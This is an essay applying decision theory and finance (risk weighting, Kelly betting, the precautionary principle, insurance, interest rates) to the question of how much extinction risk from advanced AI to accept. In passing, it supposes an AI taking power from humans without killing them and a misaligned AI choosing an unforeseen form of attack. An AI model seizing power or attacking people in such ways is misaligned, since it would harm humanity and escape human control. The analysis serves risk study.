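This differs from the risk aversion in economists' models, where each further gain adds less utility. Buchak leaves the value of outcomes unchanged and changes how much weight each one gets. Her theory can therefore explain the Allais paradox, a famous pattern in people's choices that Mogensen (2024) describes in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* with a lottery of 100 tickets. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with 89 tickets that pay $1 million, ten that pay $5 million and one that pays nothing. But if those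 89 tickets pay nothing in both options, most people prefer the gamble. The change is the same for both options, so it should not affect the choice of anyone who maximizes expected utility. Under Buchak's theory it can, because choosing the gamble means giving up a guaranteed $1 million only in the first case.

She thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, which creates a problem for anyone who decides on behalf of others. She proposes assuming that people are as risk-averse as they could reasonably be unless you know otherwise. She tentatively suggests that the limit is giving the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. The function r(p) = p^2.5 comes close to this.

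In her climate example, unrestricted emissions bring a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but lowers the value of the good outcome to 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected value, at −25 against −100. With r(p) = p^2.5, the scores are about −764 and −248, so limiting emissions ranks higher. Even an exponent of about 1.2 is enough to reverse the ranking.

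The next table applies several weightings to the AI example.

| Weighting of probability | Build if the chance of danger is below | Delay if it is below | Never build if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p, leaning toward the best case | 67% | 91% | 91% |
| p, expected value | 43% | 69% | 69% |
| p² | 24% | 45% | 45% |
| p^2.5, near Buchak's limit | 20% | 38% | 38% |

Unlike a follower of maximin, even the most cautious person in the table builds if the danger is small enough. This is Buchak's answer to Sunstein, since someone who uses her rule considers the downsides of precautions and will reject them if the downsides are too great.

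Her principle for deciding on behalf of others is less well supported. She admits that she cannot explain why people may complain that you took too much risk for them but not that you took too little. She appeals instead to ordinary practice, such as a carpool driver with broken seat belts, who needs her passengers' permission to drive without fixing the belts but not to fix them and arrive late. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think consent explains such cases better. A surgeon may perform a beneficial but risky operation on a patient who consents, without first finding out how risk-averse the patient is.

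If they are right, what matters is that AI developers expose billions of people to a serious risk without their permission. That supports Häggström's demand for consent, but not weighting the worst outcomes more heavily in every decision about AI.

### When caution favors extinction

Giving extra weight to bad outcomes does not always favor human survival. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) supposes that humanity has four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life.

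| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion very happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A middling future | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing, fund a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or fund one that painlessly raises it by the same amount. Either charity changes the probabilities of the other three outcomes in proportion. Funding the first charity adds about a billion units of expected value, because the very happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

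The ranking reverses with r(p) = p^1.5, which represents moderate risk aversion. A birdwatcher with this attitude would be about as happy with a guaranteed 35 new species as with an even chance of 100 or none. Although the very happy future is still 100 times as likely as the miserable one, it now gets a weight of only about 3 in 100 million, compared with about 15 in 100 million for the miserable one. The donor should therefore fund extinction under this rule.

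Pettigrew finds that this result holds for any starting probability of extinction and for charities with much larger or smaller effects. But at this level of risk aversion, survival becomes the better choice if the charities also do enough to improve the odds that any future is a good one. The same happens if the miserable future has a 1 in 100 million chance instead of 1 in 10 million, and nobody has good evidence for either figure.

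He also argues that even donors who are not risk-averse may have to choose this way on behalf of others. He thinks a climbing leader who cannot consult her group should turn back from a dangerous ascent if some of them would refuse it, even if most would go on. He would not always defer to the most cautious, since a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few people object. But most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too. He presents the argument as plausible, not conclusive, and does not say whether people should accept it or give up one of its assumptions.

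In the reply most relevant to AI, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that someone who fears a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, because turning a miserable future into a happy one is better than turning it into extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Trying to hasten extinction could also make misery more likely. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, so the realistic methods are war, climate disaster or reckless AI development. Each could leave survivors in a terrible world. For example, AI might take power from humans without killing them.

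They also doubt that anyone can defer to the risk attitudes of future people, because present choices affect who those people will be. For example, a parent might choose between having a cautious child with an uncertain future and having, years later, an adventurous child who is certain to be satisfied. The cautious child would have preferred the parent to choose the certain outcome, while the adventurous child would have preferred the gamble. Whichever child the parent has, deferring to that child's risk attitude implies that the parent chose wrongly.

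Mogensen objects to how Pettigrew combines people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare and applies one attitude to the total. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes means working out how good a policy is for each person, given that person's attitude to risk, and then combining the results. This method works for a fixed group, but it gives no score for people who will exist only if humanity survives, because they have no welfare in futures where humanity goes extinct. Respect for their attitudes therefore cannot justify Pettigrew's conclusion.

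None of these replies helps a donor who is personally risk-averse, values only total happiness and actually has the peaceful option Pettigrew describes. That donor can avoid the conclusion only by changing the probabilities, the values or the decision rule. Most arguments for preventing extinction from AI treat it as the worst case. Pettigrew's result shows that caution supports those arguments only if extinction is the worst case or if worse futures are unlikely enough.

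Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that a risk-weighted rule can undervalue keeping options open. In their example, civilizations on two planets have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias and will otherwise both become utopias. With r(p) = p², that gamble is not worth taking on either planet. Humanity can end itself now or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it stop civilization on the other planet too. Waiting scores −15.5 and acting now scores −2, so the rule ranks acting now higher, even though stopping both civilizations would score 0.

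This happens because waiting adds a middle outcome. Waiting halves the chance of the best outcome, from 70% to 35%, but cuts that outcome's weight by three-quarters, while the weight of the worst outcome falls by less than half. The example of the planets is far-fetched, but people often defend a pause in AI development as a way to gain options, and someone who uses Buchak's rule may have less reason to value them.

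### When the probability is a range

People can also be cautious because they do not trust the probabilities. Many would rather bet on drawing red from an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix, even if they can choose which color wins. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak distinguishes it from the attitude to risk in her theory, which can apply even when people have precise probabilities.

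One way to model ambiguity aversion is to judge each option by its lowest expected value across a plausible range of probabilities. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, lists this rule, Γ-maximin, among the conservative rules that express precaution. If the evidence supports any chance of danger from 10% to 50%, the lowest expected values are 50 for building, 52.5 for delaying and 40 for never building, so delaying is best. If the range extended to 75%, never building would be best. If it ran from 0% to 100%, the rule would become ordinary maximin.

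Suppose research narrows the range to 25–35%. The middle is still 30%, but the lowest expected value is now 65 for building and 62.25 for delaying, so an ambiguity-averse person should build. Better evidence can thus remove caution that comes from ambiguity, but someone who uses r(p) = p² should still delay at 30%, however solid that figure is.

People still have to judge how wide the range should be. If they include every published estimate, the most pessimistic one determines the outcome, because in this example building always does worst at the highest probability of danger. If they leave out the extremes, they need a reason to trust some estimates more than others, and Γ-maximin does not provide one.

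### Facts, values and rules

The thresholds in these examples are high because the payoff for extinction is only 40 units lower than the payoff for a world without AI. Suppose that building dangerous AI is worth −1,000, perhaps because future generations count, and that delay still prevents extinction. Someone who maximizes expected value should then delay once the chance of danger exceeds 1.4%. With r(p) = p² the threshold is 0.7%, and with r(p) = √p it is 2.9%.

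These three thresholds differ by a factor of about four, while estimates of the risk differ by far more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. With these payoffs, people with any of the three attitudes should delay at 20% and build at 0.12%. The two groups could therefore agree about how to treat risk and still disagree about AI policy, because they disagree mainly about the facts.

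Whether delay would help people discover the danger in time is another factual question. If it would not, delaying would end in the same disaster as building now and would still give up some of the benefits. None of these rules would then give a reason to delay, although a cautious person might choose never to build.

The payoff for extinction is mostly a question of values. The decision rule matters most among people who agree on both the payoffs and the probabilities, especially when the risk is close to a threshold. For example, at a 1% risk, someone who uses p² should delay, while someone who maximizes expected value should build.

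Maximin is the exception, because its followers would refuse to build AI whether the chance of extinction was 0.12% or 20%. A critic could try to change their minds by arguing that AI can't cause extinction, or that the worst case without AI is just as bad, but arguing that extinction is unlikely wouldn't work.

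## Ruin, repeated bets and how much to stake

Investors bet repeatedly with the same money, so anyone who loses all of it cannot recover or take later opportunities. The possibility of such a loss, called ruin, gives investors a reason for caution even if they do not give bad outcomes extra weight. Extinction would be ruin for humanity, so the rules investors follow to avoid ruin might also help people decide how much risk to accept from AI.

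### Double or nothing

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen described an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give most of his money away. Cowen asked him whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried accepted on the condition that the second Earth was out of reach of the first, since people might otherwise have settled it anyway. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence".

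Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is up 22%, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12%. All the expected value comes from about one case in 840, in which humanity wins every round and has 1,024 Earths. Every further round would raise the expected value again, so someone who maximizes expected value would never stop playing and would be certain to lose everything eventually.

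*Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024) recounts that a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) relays the judge's description of him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". His crime was taking other people's money, and a single case can't refute a theory about averages. But his customers had not agreed to the risks he took with their savings, and Häggström likewise objects that AI developers are taking risks with people who have not agreed to them.

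### The Kelly rule

Someone who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything on an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, because each extra dollar staked adds two cents to their expected wealth. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a rule for finding the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many rounds. Professional gamblers and many investors use this rule.

Suppose a bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth at even odds in every round. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If the chance of winning is p, the share of rounds won approaches p over a long series, so the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per round approaches

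g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Growth is highest where the derivative of g is zero:

p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1.

At 51%, the best stake is 2% of current wealth. The table shows what happens to $1,000 over 100 rounds. The median bettor wins 51 of them.

| Stake in each round | Log growth per round | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
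| 2% | +0.02% | $1,041 | $1,020 |
| 4% | 0 | $1,083 | $1,000 |
| 10% | −0.3% | $1,221 | $739 |
| 50% | −13% | $2,705 | Less than a cent |
| 100% | Minus infinity | $7,245 | $0 |

Average wealth rises with the stake, but median wealth peaks at a stake of 2% and then falls sharply. As the fraction staked, f, approaches 1, ln(1 − f) falls without limit, and so does the growth rate. At a stake of 99%, a bettor needs about seven wins to make up for one loss.

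Overconfidence also reduces growth under the rule. If the true chance of winning is 50.5%, a bettor who believes it is 51% and stakes 2% has no growth. Many investors therefore stake only half the amount the rule gives.

### Averages across people and over time

The physicist Ole Peters thinks this points to a basic mistake in expected-value reasoning. His standard example is a coin toss that raises wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. If many people toss once, their average wealth rises by 5%. But one person who keeps tossing gets about one tail for every head, and 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so their wealth shrinks by about 10% every two tosses. After 100 tosses, people who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while the median person has 52 cents.

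A process is ergodic if the average across many people equals the average for one person over a long time. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. Peters argues that people should maximize the growth of their wealth over time, because each person lives through only one sequence of events. He argues that this rule explains caution without appealing to tastes or psychology.

Economists reply that this amounts to choosing a utility function. In a game like this, maximizing growth ranks bets exactly as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth does, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in 1738. Paul Samuelson had already made a similar objection to Kelly's rule, including in a 1979 paper. He accepted that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a different rule for long enough, but he argued that the other bettor may care a great deal about the rare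 cases in which the different rule leaves them richer.

Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen has this form. He accepted the 99.88% chance of ending with nothing after ten rounds because he valued 1,024 Earths at 1,024 times the value of one. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested to him that utilitarian philanthropists might be neutral about risk because, unlike people who spend money on themselves, they have no diminishing returns. Bankman-Fried thought there was some truth in this, and expected people who want to help the world to be overrepresented among the most successful people and perhaps also among the least successful.

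Someone can reject his bet without adopting Kelly's rule. If extinction is worth 0 and one Earth is worth 1, a single round is worth playing only if two Earths are worth more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96. Anyone who thinks a second Earth would add less than 96% of the value of the first should therefore refuse to play even once. This takes only slight risk aversion and does not require treating extinction as infinitely bad.

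### Ruin as a reason for precaution

Small risks add up when people take them repeatedly. If each exposure carries an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin within n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, based a rule for governments on this arithmetic. Suppose people accept a tiny risk of ruin because it is a one-off. If they survive, the next one-off risk will look just as reasonable, and if they keep accepting such risks, ruin is eventually certain. The paper concludes that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

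This conclusion holds only if the risks don't shrink too quickly. If the risk starts at 1% a year and then falls by a tenth every year, the total risk never rises above about 9.5%, however long humanity lasts.

Taleb and colleagues have another argument, which applies even to a risk taken only once. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to ruin, and that whoever proposes an action that could cause it must show with near-certainty that the action is safe.

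They limit the rule to harm that could spread worldwide and be irreversible. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but its harm stays mostly local, so they accept ordinary risk management for small amounts of nuclear power. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. Critics often object that by this logic nobody should cross the road. They answer that a pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else, and that others can learn from it. They criticize Sunstein for not separating local harm from global ruin.

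The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the harm is infinite. Greaves points out that humanity must die out eventually. Extinction would therefore destroy a vast but finite future, and people can weigh a finite loss against benefits. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) accepts the paper's mathematics but finds the argument "too absolute" and its biology naive.

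The paper is more persuasive in treating doubt about models as a reason for more caution, which bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restrictions. Suppose the net effect of a technology follows a bell curve with an average gain of 10 units, and a loss of 10 units or more means ruin. With a standard deviation of 5, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 30,000. If people trust their model less and double the standard deviation, the chance rises to about 1 in 44, although the average has not changed.

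But this holds only for people who start out thinking that ruin is unlikely. If the average outcome is a loss of 15 units, doubling the standard deviation lowers the chance of ruin from 84% to 69%. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone should become less confident of that as they trust their model less.

### How the principle decides what to ignore

Taleb and colleagues allow some things that might conceivably end the world. They treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years.

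The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is a useful test case for rules against risking ruin. Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* recalls a lawsuit by the chemist Otto Rössler, who feared that the machine might create a small black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none called it impossible. A ban on every possible risk of ruin would have kept the collider switched off, but a rule that considers evidence from nature could have allowed it, because cosmic rays have caused collisions in the atmosphere at least as energetic as the collider's for billions of years.

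Superintelligent AI has no such record. A few years of safe use would not provide one, because a person can survive several rounds of Russian roulette. If a system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each time someone used it, it would have a 99% chance of getting through 100 uses safely. It would take about 30,000 safe uses to make a risk of that size implausible, and even those would be weak evidence about the next system if it were much more capable.

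The paper also compares the claim that modified crops will prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. People now use the same image for AI, as in Bove's *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026). The image fits only if declining to play is safe, which Bostrom denies in his comparison with surgery.

### Whether Taleb applies it to AI

The 2014 paper never mentions AI, though its authors meant the principle to be general. In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, Taleb calls genetic modification "a subplot" that did not appear in the first version. *The Precautionary Principle*, the project page by Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, says that the principle is not limited to modified organisms. The page includes a short statement on climate models but lists nothing on AI. Taleb did discuss AI with Kniazhevich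 in February 2026, in *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility*, but he was talking about bankruptcies among software companies and the risk of a large fall in share prices.

Others have extended the precautionary principle to AI. A reader of the investment writer Klement commented that countries can use the principle to isolate themselves from modified crops, but that isolation may be impossible with pandemics or AI. Ethics Unwrapped says that the European Union has already applied a precautionary principle through its AI Act. That law allows high-risk systems if their makers meet certain conditions, so it is much milder than a ban on anything that could cause ruin.

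AI seems to meet the paper's main conditions, since software spreads worldwide and extinction is irreversible. Taleb and colleagues want governments to remove the source of a danger or put up barriers that keep failures local. They warn against countering it with a new intervention, because the side effects may create the risks it was meant to prevent. For AI, this advice would favor stopping dangerous development over building an aligned superintelligence to guard against other AIs, which is awkward for people who worry about AI but prefer the second approach.

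### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change without assuming that the harm lasts forever. His dismal theorem assumes that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that the losses have a fat tail, meaning that extreme cases are much more likely than under a bell curve. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing weight with wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined. Weitzman derived the fat tail from limited data, which cannot rule out that the climate is far more variable than it has appeared.

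The table shows how the two assumptions interact, using made-up probabilities and a utility curvature of 2. At that curvature, if someone's consumption falls to a tenth of its earlier level, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to them as it was before.

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 50 |
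| 1/1,000 | 0.25% | 1 million | 2,500 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.125% | 100 million | 125,000 |

If the table continues this way, the chance of any of these disasters is only 2%, but the last column adds up to infinity. Society should then make almost any sacrifice today to guarantee future people one more dollar. Under a bell curve, the probabilities would eventually fall faster than the value of a dollar rises, and the total would be finite.

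William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If utility fell without limit as consumption approached zero, people would give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny chance of zero consumption. Governments spend very little on stopping asteroids, so they do not behave as if they had this preference.

Robert Pindyck found that if the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling, a distribution with a thin tail can justify as much spending as one with a fat tail, or more. He also pointed out that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, and a society cannot spend nearly all its income on preventing each of them.

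A ceiling on the value of an extra dollar makes the total finite, but the total then depends on where the ceiling is set. If an extra dollar can never be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth today, the last column of the table adds up to 101. With a ceiling of a million times, it adds up to 5,051. Weitzman knew this, and in his paper he kept consumption above a minimum tied to the value of a statistical life. His theorem describes what happens as that value rises without limit. He took the result as a warning about cost-benefit studies that ignore the tail, because their conclusions depend on numbers that nobody knows.

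Kelly's rule and Weitzman's theorem both use a utility scale that falls without limit as wealth or consumption approaches zero, which makes ruin infinitely bad. Jones's models use a finite value of life, which limits the loss, so they give finite budgets for safety.

A Kelly bettor never stakes everything unless winning is certain, because logarithmic utility assigns minus infinity to losing everything. Jones also uses logarithmic utility in one version of his growth model, but he gives extinction a utility of zero. He therefore accepts a total extinction risk of 33% in exchange for 55 times the consumption.

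### What carries over to AI

The total risk from AI grows whenever people keep taking new risks, as when a regulator approves AI systems one at a time. To keep the total risk from ten systems below 10%, for example, the regulator could accept a risk of only about 1% from each.

The formula overstates the total if the risks share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers' safety methods are sound and every new system is safe, and a 50% chance that the methods are flawed and each new system carries a 1% risk. Each system then has an average risk of 0.5%, and treating 100 systems as independent gives a total of 39%. The correct figure is 32%, because there is a 50% chance that none of the systems carries any risk. If all 100 systems prove harmless, the chance that the methods are flawed falls from 50% to 27%.

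Kelly's advice not to stake everything is useful where people can limit what they expose, for example by trying a new system in one hospital or city before using it everywhere. This limits the stake only if a failure doesn't spread. An AI system able to kill everyone puts all of humanity at stake even if only 2% of people use it. Safety research can make such a failure less likely, but it can't limit the stake to those 2%.

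The case for the Kelly rule also depends on a long series of bets, in which luck averages out. If humanity develops superintelligence only once, there is no long run in which a more cautious policy could do better. People can still use logarithmic utility for a single decision, but they have to defend it as a judgment about value.

Sunstein's objection applies to a ban on ruin when every option carries some risk of extinction. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 5% if companies build advanced AI now, 3% if they wait, and 0.5%, from pandemics and nuclear war, if nobody ever builds it. The ban forbids all three options, and calling extinction infinitely bad gives them all an expected value of minus infinity.

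One fix is to choose the option with the lowest extinction risk and consider everything else only to break ties. A writer in the Khaleej Times attributes this rule to Ord and rejects it. The rule would require enslaving most of humanity for several centuries if that reduced extinction risk and still left a flourishing future possible. It would also require giving up all the benefits of AI to reduce the risk from 0.5% to 0.49%.

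Prompted by public discussion of AI, Price (2023) proposes a milder rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. This rule supports taking a 1% chance of extinction very seriously, but it does not determine how much to give up to reduce that chance. To decide that, people still need a finite value for what they could lose.

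### A single transition or a yearly danger

How far the arithmetic of ruin applies to AI depends on whether the risk occurs once or recurs. The table compares a one-off risk of 10%, a steady risk of 1% a year, and a risk that starts at 1% a year and falls by a tenth each year.

| Total risk after | One-off 10% | Steady 1% a year | 1% a year, falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 10% | 6% |
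| 50 years | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| 100 years | 10% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 years | 10% | 99% | 10% |

After ten years, the one-off and steady risks are almost equal, so a forecast that covers only the next decade cannot distinguish them. Many public estimates don't specify a period. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity without saying by when. If this is the total risk from the arrival of superintelligence, it stays at 10–20% however long humanity lasts. If it were the risk in each decade, it would compound to 65–89% over a century.

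The best response also depends on whether the risk comes once or every year. If the danger comes only with the transition to superintelligence, delaying the transition by a year reduces the risk only if people use that year to make it safer. If the danger comes from systems already in use, for instance because they help people design pathogens, each year without those systems avoids that year's risk. Cutting a steady yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% lowers the total risk over a century from about 63% to 39%.

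AI could also pose both kinds of danger. If the transition carries a 10% risk and each year afterwards carries 0.1%, the total risk is about 19% after a century and 67% after a thousand years. Removing the transition risk entirely would lower the thousand-year figure only to 63%.

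## Tail-loss measures, insurance, market prices and limited liability

Banks and insurers also face losses that could ruin them, and they have standard ways to measure, share and price those losses. Most of these methods assume that both the payer and the recipient will still exist after the loss.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk is the loss that a firm is unlikely to exceed at a chosen level of confidence. If a bank's 99% value at risk over ten days is $50 million, it has at most a 1% chance of losing more than that in the period. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, so it also depends on how bad those cases are.

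Suppose AI has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction within ten years and otherwise causes no loss. Out of 1,000 equally likely outcomes, five are extinction and the other 995 involve no loss. The 99% value at risk is the loss just outside the worst ten outcomes, which is zero. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss across those ten, which is half the loss from extinction.

Turning that half into a dollar figure requires a finite value for extinction. If only living Americans count, at $10 million a life, the loss is $3.3 quadrillion and the expected shortfall is $1.65 quadrillion. Taleb and his co-authors treat ruin as an infinite loss, which would make the expected shortfall infinite too.

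The next table sets the value of everything lost at 100 units.

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 2% | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 20 | 100 | 100 |

When the probability of extinction is below 1%, expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes) is 100 times the expected loss, so it ranks policies as expected value does. Above 1%, every outcome in the worst 1% is extinction, so neither expected shortfall nor value at risk changes as the probability rises. A regulator who relied on either measure would give a developer no credit for cutting the risk from 20% to 2%, although that would reduce the expected loss nine times as much as eliminating a 2% risk.

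Value at risk can also understate a danger when its sources are assessed separately. If two AI systems each carry an independent 0.6% chance of causing extinction, each has a 99% value at risk of zero. Together they carry a risk of about 1.2%, which is above the 1% threshold, so their combined value at risk is the loss of everything.

A bank can check its value-at-risk estimates against its actual losses. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct one-day 99% value at risk on two or three days, and ten such days would suggest that the model is wrong. Estimates of extinction risk cannot be checked this way, because anyone alive to examine the record will find no extinction in it, whether the risk was negligible or large.

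Diversification and hedging fail against extinction for a similar reason. An investor who owns shares in 1,000 companies loses little when one goes bankrupt, but extinction would destroy the value of all of them. A hedge is a contract that pays when something else loses value, and it depends on the other party being able to pay. The insurer AIG had sold so much protection against losses on mortgage investments that it needed a government rescue in 2008. Extinction would leave no government to rescue the seller and no buyer to collect the payment.

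### How insurers price rare catastrophes

An insurer that covers 10,000 scattered houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down this year, expects about 100 to burn and will almost never see more than 150 burn. If the houses stand together and only a wildfire could burn them, the expected number is still 100. But the insurer now has a 1% chance of receiving 10,000 claims at once, and it has to be able to pay them.

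Being able to pay for a rare disaster is expensive. Suppose a hurricane has a 1% chance each year of costing an insurer $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year, but the insurer must have $100 million available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting their capital at risk, the premium must be about $5.7 million before expenses. Insurers call the $4.7 million above the expected loss a loading, and they usually charge a larger one when they distrust their estimate of the risk.

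Insurers can rarely make that estimate directly, because few places have a long enough record of extreme hurricanes. Instead, they simulate thousands of possible storm seasons and calculate the damage each would do to the buildings they cover. They then pass on part of the largest losses to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers and spread their own risks across many countries.

Insurers can also sell catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a trust and earn interest well above the safe rate. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, the insurer takes some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back. The insurer can collect even if the disaster bankrupts the investors, because their money is already in the trust. Investors like these bonds partly because hurricanes rarely coincide with stock market crashes. A major AI disaster probably would coincide with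 one, so investors would want a higher return.

Any firm could sell insurance against human extinction for a dollar, since nobody would be left to make a claim. The price therefore couldn't be used to estimate the probability of extinction.

### Invented disasters and real underwriters

Insurers have no record of terrorists spreading radioactive material through an American city, so a US government program asks each insurer to estimate its claims for property damage, business interruption and worker injuries from a hypothetical attack. In the scenario, a car bomb in central Atlanta scatters cesium-137 over neighborhoods up to about ten kilometers away.

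*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar exercise for advanced AI. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. The organizers would combine these estimates with others based on real events, publish the result and commission another story. Each round would add a danger that nobody had considered.

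The paper models how much expected loss people overlook without this exercise. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who does not work through scenarios has only a probability π of noticing the danger, and so underestimates the loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. Suppose a catastrophe costs $500 billion and happens once in 1,000 years on average, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of noticing it underestimates the annual loss by an average of $400 million.

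These are proofs about a model, and Carpenter and colleagues did not test the process on real underwriters. The advantage follows largely from assuming that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If a frightening story leads them to overestimate the risk, an analyst who ignored the story may come closer to the truth. The paper proposes keeping the writers and underwriters separate, which helps if the underwriters become more skeptical as the stories become more extreme, but no one knows whether they would.

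The terrorism exercise is also only a partial precedent, because insurers mainly estimate how large their losses would be. In the AI version they would also have to estimate probabilities, which is harder. A bomb on a particular street corner on a particular morning has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to estimate the risk of a whole class of similar attacks. To decide what belongs in the class, they would need comparable cases, which Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing for AI.

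The model assumes that catastrophes have a finite average cost, which avoids the infinite totals in Weitzman's theorem. It also treats catastrophes as independent, although the paper acknowledges that one failure could set off others. Unlike a hurricane, a misaligned AI might choose a form of attack that people had not imagined, so the paper suggests keeping some scenarios private. It also warns governments not to impose the strictest possible rules merely because someone has imagined the end of the world.

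### Where cover has to stop

Insurers can cover AI losses that are limited in size and strike customers at different times, such as a wrong diagnosis, bad financial advice or a break-in at one company. This is harder when thousands of customers rely on the same model, because a single flaw could produce claims from all of them in the same week. An insurer can cap its total payout for any one model, or a government can agree to share the largest losses, as the US government does for terrorism.

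Governments can spread a loss over many taxpayers and many years, but no government or insurer could pay for a harm of $100 trillion, which is close to a year's output of the world economy. Compensation would therefore be impossible even for some disasters that fall far short of extinction.

Insurance could still affect the most extreme risks indirectly. If insurers charged less to developers who monitor their systems well, some developers would improve their monitoring, which might also make a loss of control less likely. But insurers have a reason to reward a precaution only if it reduces the claims they expect to pay, so a developer that spent heavily on preventing extinction without reducing ordinary accidents would get no discount.

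### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets might provide a probability that does not depend on surveys or professional forecasters. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors' beliefs about AI should affect real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or to be dead by then. If either belief spreads, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so rates rise.

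In the simplest version of the theory,

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will not live to see it. The term σ measures how willing they are to move consumption between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

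The following table applies this theory to ten-year bonds. It assumes that growth would otherwise be 1% and that any explosive growth starts immediately.

| What investors expect over the next ten years | Rise in the ten-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.5% chance of extinction | 0.05 |
| 10% chance of extinction | 1.1 |
| 10% chance of 30% annual growth | 1.0 |
| 30% annual growth for certain | 29 |

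The two middle rows are almost identical because, in one case out of ten, a dollar in ten years has almost no value to investors, who are either dead or already rich. The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a study of bond prices, called these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and concluded that, in its model, asset prices cannot be used to tell them apart.

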